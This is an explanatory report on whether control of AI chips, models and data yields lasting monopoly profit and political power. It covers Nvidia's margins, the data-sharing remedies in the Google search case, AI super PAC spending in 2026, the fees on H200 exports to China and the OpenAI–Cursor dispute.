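Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a model cost $1 billion to train and lost all its customers after four months, it would have to earn $250 million a month above its running costs to pay for its training. Many customers stay longer. The investment research firm PitchBook estimates in *Anthropic* (2026) that a lead on benchmarks halves every six to 12 months, while the cost of switching keeps large corporate customers in place. At that rate, between a sixteenth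 and a quarter of a lead would remain after two years. This is an analyst's judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that lasting profit would have to come mainly from customers who find it hard to leave.

Anthropic's third quarter is a small test of this. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's competing GPT-6 Astra. By his figures, Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, though more slowly than before. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a new version of its Fable model at a lower price, while some companies were cutting their AI spending. Customers evidently don't leave as soon as a better model appears, but they care enough about price and quality to limit what a developer can charge.

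### Custom chips and shortages

Nvidia's largest customers have a strong reason to design their own chips. A hyperscaler that buys a million chips a year at $40,000 each would save $20 billion a year if it could produce equivalent chips for $20,000 each, including design costs.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion worth of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, or 56% of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Their purchases grew by 71% in a year, while other customers' purchases grew by 195%. The hyperscalers may be shifting towards their own chips, or the newer cloud companies may be growing faster from a smaller base. Either way, Nvidia's gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) was slightly higher than a year earlier, so custom chips had not yet pushed it down.

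Shortages also protect Nvidia's profit, though they could let its suppliers take some of it. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and Nvidia attributed most of the latest increase to multi-year memory contracts. These contracts may leave less memory for competing chip designers, but Nvidia would have to honour them even if demand for AI fell.

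Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter. More expensive memory is a plausible reason. The company also expects revenue of about $130 billion, so its gross profit would still rise from about $87 billion to about $93 billion.

A shortage of electricity benefits anyone who already has a working data centre, because newcomers may wait years for a grid connection. Developers are looking for ways to avoid the wait. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had made commitments worth $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators, although Reuters could not verify the report. The rent from these shortages should shrink as memory factories, power stations and grid connections catch up with demand.

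### A lasting surplus in licence fees?

Nvidia earns most of today's profit, but Wossnig expects the lasting surplus to go to the owners of AI models. Wossnig argues that many companies can rent similar chips, so competition will push down the return on them, while leading models and their brands will stay scarce. Wossnig concedes that this surplus had not yet appeared, because the leading developers were still making losses.

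*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* explores what would happen if it did. The simulated country has 2,000 households, a government, and companies that automate their work. Half of the economy uses robots and the other half uses AI. A foreign developer owns the AI and charges a licence fee, which includes a markup equal to a quarter of the value that the AI half produces. In the long run this markup takes about 13% of the country's output each year. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a quarter of a half is 12.5%, so the simulation is more useful for comparing taxes than for predicting how large the surplus will be.

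Companies don't pay ordinary corporate tax on the fee because they can deduct it from their profits. Suppose a British company takes in £100 million and spends £60 million on staff and other costs. At a 25% tax rate, it would owe £10 million on its £40 million profit. If it also pays a £30 million AI licence fee, its taxable profit falls to £10 million and its tax to £2.5 million. The developer may owe tax on the fee in the country where it records the income, which may not be Britain. Wossnig notes that OpenAI's British and European customers sign contracts with its Irish company or its American parent.

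| Policy in the simulated country | Revenue, share of output | Foreign owners' final share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the surplus when it leaves the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The last column shows one form of the loop between money and control. The foreign developer uses its surplus to buy shares in local companies, which bring it more income. But in this version of the simulation, it can spend the surplus only on assets in that country. When Wossnig lets it take some of its earnings home as goods, it acquires less of the country's capital.

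The taxes that reach the surplus also have limits. If the developer can record its income in a low-tax country, the revenue from a full set of these taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. If the developer responds to a tax by supplying less AI, output may fall by about a fifth. Tax treaties usually cap taxes on fees leaving the country at well below 30%.

The developer's home country has an easier task because it can tax the owners' wealth and capital income directly. For other countries, where the customer is matters more than where the chips are. This gives the token tax in *Position*, which goes to the customer's country, an advantage over a tax on data centres.

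Competition would remove the surplus that a government could tax. In the simulation, when open-weight models match the leading ones, the developer can no longer charge a markup, and foreign ownership falls towards zero. A government that relied on a levy on AI profits would therefore have an incentive not to break up the monopoly that earned them, because it would lose revenue.

### Competition cases

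By the end of 2025, competition authorities had opened many inquiries into AI chips and cloud services but had done little to reduce anyone's profits. In the United States, journalists citing unnamed sources reported that the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia and that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses. Neither agency had taken the companies to court over those matters.

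The European Commission opened inquiries in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the extra duties that the Digital Markets Act places on the most powerful online platforms. A year earlier, it had approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing chips among users. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, and recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft further. The authority had already decided it could not treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It had reached similar decisions on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

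China went furthest against Nvidia. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. The case concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which China had approved with conditions. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so protecting competition may not have been the regulator's only aim.

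Cloud remedies could make it easier for customers to change suppliers, which would limit what a hyperscaler can charge. Cases against Nvidia could stop it from using contracts to keep rivals out, but they could not quickly give those rivals more memory or manufacturing capacity. Merger law does little about partnerships in which a supplier gains influence without gaining control.

### What a lasting monopoly profit would look like

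A company with a lasting monopoly would keep earning a much higher return on its capital than its investors require, even after setting aside enough to replace its equipment. If a company does this through several generations of chips, after shortages have ended and competitors have had time to build, the excess return probably comes from market power.

Nvidia's accounts show a high return, but not yet that it can last. In its financial year to January 2023, just before the AI boom, it made an operating profit of $4.2 billion, which it now earns about every five days. Its current margins have lasted less than four years, during which customers have wanted more chips than the industry could make. Those margins will be tested when memory and manufacturing capacity are plentiful and the hyperscalers have more chips of their own.

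Nvidia also returns much of its profit to shareholders, including $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks in the quarter to October 2026. Its managers can no longer use that money to strengthen the company's position, although large shareholders can spend their part of it on politics.

To show that its AI profit can last, a hyperscaler would have to publish accounts in which AI income covers the cost of replacing its chips and leaves cash over, without help from advertising or new investors. A developer would have to keep its prices well above running costs for years after an open-weight model matched its own, and still make a large profit after paying to train the next model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published accounts showing this.

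## Can data be monopolised?

A company that cannot keep charging high prices for chips or models might still profit from data that nobody else has. But data is harder to keep from others than compute is. Ten developers can train on the same million medical scans at once, but two can't both use the same chip at full capacity. Economists call goods like data non-rival, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Copying the scans also costs almost nothing, and an owner who loses control of one copy may never regain it.

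*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because another copy costs so little. Anyone who pays to produce information therefore has to restrict access to earn the money back. An owner can keep the information secret, rely on copyright, sign exclusive contracts or control the source of the data, such as a search engine's results page.

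The value of data also depends on what else its holder has. Accident records are more useful to an insurer that knows what cars its customers drive, and a trillion words of text are little use to a developer without chips to train a model on them.

### Web text and licensed archives

Language models learn much of what they know from public web pages, which any company can copy unless the site's owner blocks it. Finding the useful pages is harder. In the American antitrust case over Google's search engine, witnesses described an "80–20 problem". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explains in its decision on remedies that a newcomer with enough money can fairly soon build an index of web pages that answers 80% of queries. The other 20% depend on obscure pages that the newcomer may not know exist.

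Google might also have access to more pages, because a website loses visitors if it blocks Google but few if it blocks an unknown company. The judge, Amit Mehta, saw some evidence of this advantage, but a Google executive testified that publishers don't often block other companies.

Archives behind a paywall are easier to control, but their owners usually have reason to sell to more than one buyer. Suppose a newspaper archive is worth $10 million a year to each of five developers. The publisher could earn up to $50 million a year by licensing it to all of them. A developer that wanted exclusive access would have to pay more than that, which makes sense only if keeping the archive from its four competitors is worth over $40 million a year to it. By 2020, Microsoft had made hundreds of agreements to obtain data for its search engine, and OpenAI has deals with publishers. Judge Mehta found no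 evidence that Google's rivals were unable to buy such data on ordinary commercial terms.

Vincent and colleagues note that AI developers have also trained on scraped and sometimes pirated work without paying for it. This makes a monopoly over text harder to maintain, but at the expense of the writers. If courts make developers pay, the richest will find it easiest.

### How clicks improve a search engine

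Records of what users do are harder for a competitor to obtain, because collecting them requires a product that people already use. A search engine records which results people click, how long they stay and whether they come back to try another. It uses these records to correct misspelled queries, rank results and decide which pages to crawl again. Better results attract more people, whose clicks improve the results further.

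The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its American rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of its ranking systems, Navboost, was trained on 13 months of clicks. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have needed more than 17 years to collect as many. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The gap matters most for rare queries, because both engines receive many common ones, such as searches for the weather.

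Money speeds up this loop. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) describes it, more searches bring more advertising revenue, which a search engine can spend on becoming the default on phones and browsers. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for such placement, almost four times all its other search costs. About half of American queries went through defaults covered by these agreements. Google was thus using monopoly profit to protect its monopoly, and in August 2024 the court ruled that it had broken the law.

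### How much does more data help?

As with AI that speeds up AI research, the loop can be real and still fade. Suppose a search engine gains 10% more users and therefore 10% more data, and the improvement attracts another 2%. If each further round is also a fifth the size of the one before, the total gain is 12.5%. In general, an initial gain of g grows to

g / (1 − e)

where e is the percentage rise in users that follows from 1% more data (0.2 in this example). The gains fade unless e reaches 1.

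For an established search engine on desktop computers, e appears to be far below 1. Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Bing had Google's data, the share of Bing's users who click on a link would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% and its market share would change by roughly 1%, though they called the second estimate more speculative. The District Court points out that the study covered only desktop searches, where Bing is already about as good as Google. Bing might gain more on mobile devices, where it handles only 1.3% of queries.

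Nobody in the case established the point at which returns from more data fall off. A Google executive testified that each additional piece of data adds less than the one before, although the total value keeps rising a little. In 2017 Google cut the click history used by Navboost from 18 months to 13. The oldest clicks may have added little or gone out of date. Small search engines can gain much more from extra data, and the head of one, DuckDuckGo, testified that it lacked the scale to run all the experiments it wanted.

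Distribution seems to matter at least as much as data. Google's data helped it stay ahead, but its payments for default placement kept rivals from reaching users. Microsoft believes that AI has helped Bing close the quality gap with Google on desktop computers, yet no additional company has chosen Bing as its default. Bing handles about 80% of searches on Microsoft's own browser, where it is the default. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and used AI to rank results. It shut down within four years, partly because it could not reach enough people.

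### What Google has to share

The Justice Department and a large group of states, which had sued Google, asked Judge Mehta to make the company share much of its data and stop paying for default placement. He granted part of the request in September 2025 and entered the final judgment in December.

| Subject of the request | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| Facts about the pages in Google's index | Google must share one snapshot, at cost, with page addresses, duplicates, dates of first and latest visits, spam scores and device type |
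| Google's scores for page quality and popularity | Google can keep them private |
| Records of queries and clicks | Google must share some of them |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of 5 billion people, places and things | Google can keep it private |
| Search results | Google must supply them for five years, for up to 40% of a rival's queries in the first year and a falling share after that |
| Text advertisements | Google must supply them for five years |
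| Payments for default placement | Google can still pay, but not for exclusivity |
| The Chrome browser | Google can keep it |

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* quotes the judge's description of click-and-query data as "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage". The judge limited rivals to a single snapshot of the index data so that they would still have to do their own work. The snapshot will show them which pages are worth visiting, but they will have to fetch and process the pages themselves.

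AI developers can apply for the data too if they plan to compete in search. Chatbots increasingly look up web pages before answering, so they need a good index. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that no existing search engine could displace Google but that an AI company might if it had a larger index. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that Google objects because AI products did not exist during the period the lawsuit covered and their makers are succeeding without Google's help.

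Critics disagree about whether the order goes too far or not far enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries that the judge narrowed the data sharing so much that it may not work. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, questions whether he separated the scale Google gained unlawfully from the scale it earned through better products. The judge did not try to calculate how much came from each source. That makes the order harder to justify as a precise correction, but it is hard to estimate how many people would have chosen Google without the agreements.

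Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, and the plaintiffs want the appeals court to reconsider the ban on payments. In May 2026 Judge Mehta refused to pause the remedies because data sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Data sharing still wasn't ready at the end of October (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). Google has therefore kept its data advantage for more than two years since losing the case, while AI has been changing how people search.

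### Making data instead of collecting it

A monopoly on data loses value if competitors can manage with less of it. According to the 2024 ruling, Google's older ranking systems learned from up to 1 trillion examples, while newer ones need only 1 billion. If suitable examples were for sale at one cent each, a rival would need up to $10 billion to train an older system and $10 million to train a newer one. But Google had added the newer systems to the older ones without replacing them, and the court found that AI had not removed the need for user data in search.

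AI developers also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers. Any company with enough money can hire such experts, so this favours rich companies whether or not they have many users.

Developers can also use another model to generate training examples, known as synthetic data. A company that sells access to a leading model finds it hard to stop others from training their own models on its answers. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer patterns in the original data. Fresh data from people can reduce this problem, so companies that have it keep some of their advantage.

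A model can also practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that learned to reason largely by trial and error on mathematics, programming and similar problems. This kind of training reduces the need for human examples but increases the need for chips, because every attempt uses compute. If a model needs 1,000 attempts at each of a million problems and each attempt costs 10 cents, the practice costs $100 million.

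Synthetic data and simulated tasks work less well where no computer can check the result, such as whether a piece of advice was useful. Users can provide that information, which favours companies that already have many users. These methods therefore weaken the position of someone who owns only an archive, but may strengthen that of a company with both users and compute.

### Control by country

*Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025), a paper from the Quebec research centre CIRANO, argues that data and compute matter more than talent or clever algorithms. Marty and Warin conclude that only a few companies in a few countries can train the most capable models, which leaves most governments dependent on foreign systems. They think DeepSeek's efficient methods reduce this dependence only slightly. They also cite opposing work by Abbott and Marar, who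 argue that start-ups can get the data they need from open data, data markets and synthetic data, and that a small model trained on the right data can beat a larger one.

Data depends much less on location than compute does, although Marty and Warin treat the two as similar barriers. A French developer can download the same public web pages as an American one within days, while a shipment of chips may need an export licence. A country has the most control over data when it can decide by law who may use records about its residents, or when its companies run the services that the rest of the world uses. Evidence from search also suggests that adding more data of the same kind brings smaller and smaller improvements, whereas Marty and Warin expect ten times as much data or compute to bring disproportionate ones.

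### Bargaining over data

Diminishing returns weaken the bargaining position of people who supply data. Suppose 1,000 newspapers supply similar articles to a developer. Losing one of them might cost the developer $1,000, because the other 999 cover much the same events, but losing all of them might cost it $100 million. A newspaper that negotiates alone can't get more than $1,000. If all of them negotiated together, they could ask for up to $100,000 each.

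Vincent and colleagues therefore want journalists, researchers, artists and users to form groups that bargain with AI developers over payment and permitted uses. They also want governments to explicitly exempt these groups from antitrust law, which competing sellers may break by agreeing on terms. They openly propose several lasting centres of market power instead of one, because they fear that otherwise each merger of data and capital would make the combined owner more powerful than its separate parts, with no natural limit.

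Evidence from search suggests that such unlimited growth is less likely, at least when an owner adds more of the same kind of data. Collective bargaining would also be difficult, because members would be tempted to sell separately and developers could use synthetic data, older copies or suppliers outside the group. High fees might also keep out small developers, leaving the largest ones with less competition. Bargaining has the best chance of working for new material that a group can withhold, such as tomorrow's news or unpublished research.

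### Income and surveillance

Data earns its owner rent only if others lack it and someone will pay for it or for a product based on it. A government can use data for surveillance even if neither condition holds. Data is hard to monopolise because it is easy to copy, but this also makes it easy to use for surveillance. Because data is non-rival, a company can give the police a copy of its location records and still use the original to sell advertisements.

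Data can also have increasing returns. Another billion clicks may barely improve a search engine, but adding a different kind of record about the same people can reveal far more about each of them. In a city of 1 million, a fact that is true of one person in 100 narrows a search to 10,000 people. Combining three unrelated facts of this kind, each held by a different agency, narrows it to about one person.

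Governments have records that no company can reproduce, because the law obliges people to report their income, register their children and show their passports. In March 2025 an American executive order told federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing and combining their unclassified records, as far as the law allows. Merging records has legitimate uses, such as comparing bank and tax records to find undeclared income. But it can also allow governments to use information against the people who gave it for another purpose. During the Second World War the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped it plan their removal to camps.

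A ruler could use merged records to find opponents or check the loyalty of supporters, even if the data earned no money. With AI to search the records, the ruler would need fewer clerks who might object. The risk depends largely on who can refuse a request for data. Estonia keeps its agencies' databases separate and links them through a system that logs requests. For many of their records, residents can see who has looked at them. Where a government puts everything into one database, officials at the tax or health agency may no longer be able to refuse requests.

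## Has control of AI inputs been turned into political power?

A company or government that controls chips, models or data can use them politically by spending the income from them or refusing to supply them. There are examples of both, nearly all recent. Each raises the same questions: what the holder controlled, what it gained, what political effect that had, whether anyone broke the rules, and who could object. Lawful lobbying and election spending are forms of influence but are not in themselves illegitimate power.

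### Election money in 2026

American law lets political committees called super PACs spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its largest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million together, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First, which wants stricter rules, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

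NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, 42 would win on average without it. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’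 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

The networks spent more in the primaries, where candidates are less well known. They put $21.3 million into a single Democratic primary in New York, mostly over Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. He lost in June. By NDTV Profit's slightly different count, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, so the side with less money won. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Forethought fears that this kind of staff pressure would disappear if AI replaced employees.

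Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The super PAC did not respond to The Intercept, which reported the payments. If the watchdog is right, Leading the Future has made it harder for voters to trace its spending and object to it.

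Little of this money came from rents on AI inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money, so their founders' fortunes depended largely on what investors expected the companies to earn later. Nvidia, which earns the most from AI compute, is not among the main donors that HR NEWS and Sledge name. Elon Musk, who made most of his fortune in cars and rockets, spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined.

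Lobbying costs far less than elections. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. OpenAI's spending was about 0.02% of its revenue, the same proportion that Zingales found for Google in 2014. These totals leave out advertising, donations to think tanks and most work by people who advise on lobbying without registering as lobbyists.

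### Does money change votes or laws?

Political scientists have found that campaign money persuades few voters in general elections. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Campaigns have more effect in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. The AI committees' preference for primaries fits this finding.

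The evidence that donations change legislators' votes is also weak. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that in three-quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes in the wrong direction. But donors do get more attention. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available if the group described the attendees as donors.

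Lobbying can be worth paying for even when its effect is small. Karam Kang estimated in 2016 that lobbying changed an energy bill's chance of passing only slightly, but that the average return was over 130% because the bills mattered so much to the companies. This helps explain how Zingales's circle could work with small sums.

Studies of votes may miss bills that legislators were afraid to propose. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accuses Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future says it supports responsible policies that protect workers and families. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to stop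 a bill, so blocking a law should cost less than passing one.

Candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public opinion also works against the funders. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and NDTV Profit quotes a former White House adviser who expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

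The European Commission proposed faster environmental reviews for data centres and a 90-day limit on public consultation. *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*, by the campaign group Balanced Economy Project, notes that Microsoft and Amazon had lobbied beforehand, and argues that investors have captured governments. Governments say they want data centres for economic growth. The companies got something they had asked for, but the Commission might have proposed it anyway.

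AI companies also deal directly with the president. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Donald Trump that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press reported that Trump called it self-policing. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Congress did not vote on its terms. The companies may have avoided stricter rules by signing, or the president may have gained a new way to pressure them.

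### A share of chip sales to China

The clearest example of a government raising money from control over AI chips began in August 2025, when the White House confirmed that it would take 15% of the revenue from two chips sold to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 (Axios, 2025). The government had previously restricted these sales on security grounds. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's rules for taking part in world markets, according to TechTarget. Nvidia's H20 sales under the new licences came to only about $60 million, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million.

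In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China a much faster chip, the H200, if the US government received 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The policy followed his lobbying closely, but Trump had also just met China's president, Xi Jinping, and may have had diplomatic reasons.

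TSMC makes the H200 chips in Taiwan, so they would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. A January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country for testing. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that the rule and the tariff together work as an export fee.

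The rule caps China's purchases of each chip at half the number American customers have bought. CNAS estimated that this would allow up to 850,000 H200s. If each sold for $30,000, the U.S. government would collect about $6.4 billion, or a little over 0.1% of annual federal revenue. That is far too little to make the United States a rentier state.

Actual sales were much smaller, because Beijing held up the imports. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, it would have raised about $600 million. In November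 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China.

The president established a way to collect money from a company in return for lifting a restriction that his administration controls. He did not gain a private fund to reward supporters, because tariff revenue goes to the Treasury and the Constitution requires Congress to approve how the government spends it.

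### Can a president raise money this way?

In the United States, only Congress can impose taxes, although it has given the president some power over tariffs. It is unclear whether the 25% charge stays within that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out three possible objections to the charge.

The president relied on a law that lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Critics doubt that the tariff adjusts imports, since it exempts chips for most American uses and falls mainly on chips that enter the country only for testing. Another law bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an application for an export licence. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, even if Congress approves them.

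Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the charge is an import tariff. It might apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips there. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some freedom in using tariff laws. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, so it is hard to predict who would win.

Finding someone who could challenge the payment in court is also hard. Nvidia would have a direct interest, but if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but only to see its records. Because those best placed to challenge the payment have reason to accept it, Congress is the main remaining check.

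Members of both parties have objected to the 15% deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that it could encourage governments to approve sales that strengthen China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "a dangerous misuse of export controls", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

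Moolenaar's concern applies even if the courts find the charge lawful. A government that earns money from exceptions to a security rule has a financial reason to keep the rule and sell more exceptions. The sums so far are too small to suggest that money drove American policy.

### Chips for the Gulf

Governments can also decide which foreign buyers get chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates much greater access to advanced AI chips. Reuters reported that the draft terms allowed up to 500,000 a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and most of the rest to American companies building data centres there. In November, as a first step, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each.

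The New York Times reported in *Anatomy of Two Giant Deals* (2025) that the agreement came two weeks after a deal that benefited the president's family. MGX, an Emirati investment firm, was buying a stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company founded by the Trump family and the family of the presidential envoy Steve Witkoff. World Liberty can invest the dollars it receives for the currency, which would earn it $80 million a year at 4% interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump took office, an investment company backed by Tahnoon had also agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

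The New York Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in selling the stake and that the sale had nothing to do with chips. The White House denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

If officials had traded chips for private payments, that would clearly be illegitimate power, because they would have used public control of a scarce resource to enrich themselves. The known facts show a conflict between public duties and family interests, but they don't show such a trade. The main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president, though it covers his envoys. Democrats in Congress called for investigations but could not issue subpoenas while they were in the minority. They would gain that power in the House if they won a majority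 there in the 2026 elections.

### Refusing to sell

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, giving up money to slow a rival, as it did with its oil embargo on Japan. The restrictions have had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, in which DeepSeek's founder said he had asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and received 16,000.

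The restrictions also gave Washington something to offer Beijing, but Washington could not make China accept it on American terms. When the United States offered the H200, China set up its own approval system. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by August 2026, although American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000. China apparently preferred a shortage now to continued dependence on Nvidia. Sastry and colleagues expected countries denied chips to respond this way.

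Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where they do this. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Congress gave the executive authority over chip exports by law, so using it is legal. But the law lets the Commerce Department tighten or loosen the controls without asking Congress each time. CNAS describes the H200 limit as a statement of current policy, because the administration can approve larger sales at any time. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push* reports that members of both parties support the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a larger role, and bills that would let Congress block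 sales the administration has already approved. Other proposals would require companies to track their chips. The foreign buyers affected by the controls cannot vote on these policies, as is true of most foreign policy.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A company can withhold AI too. SpaceX, which Elon Musk partly owns and which includes OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought the programming tool Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

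Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had relied on OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure". But he said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still have reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, or by connecting their own OpenAI accounts.

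OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended Cursor's access in November and signed a new agreement on 2 December with stronger protections for its models, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Neither company disclosed the price. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, or that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI.

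OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, so the notice appears to have been lawful. The threat may have helped OpenAI get better terms, but it gave the company no control over a government or the public. OpenAI also had limited leverage over Cursor, which could manage without it. A public agency with no other supplier would have been in a weaker position.

### Kickbacks in Indonesia

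The most clearly illegal case involved much less money. Investigators found that Indonesian officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre to favour one supplier in return for kickbacks. They estimated that the state lost 140.8 billion rupiah, or less than $9 million. The authorities held the officials accountable.

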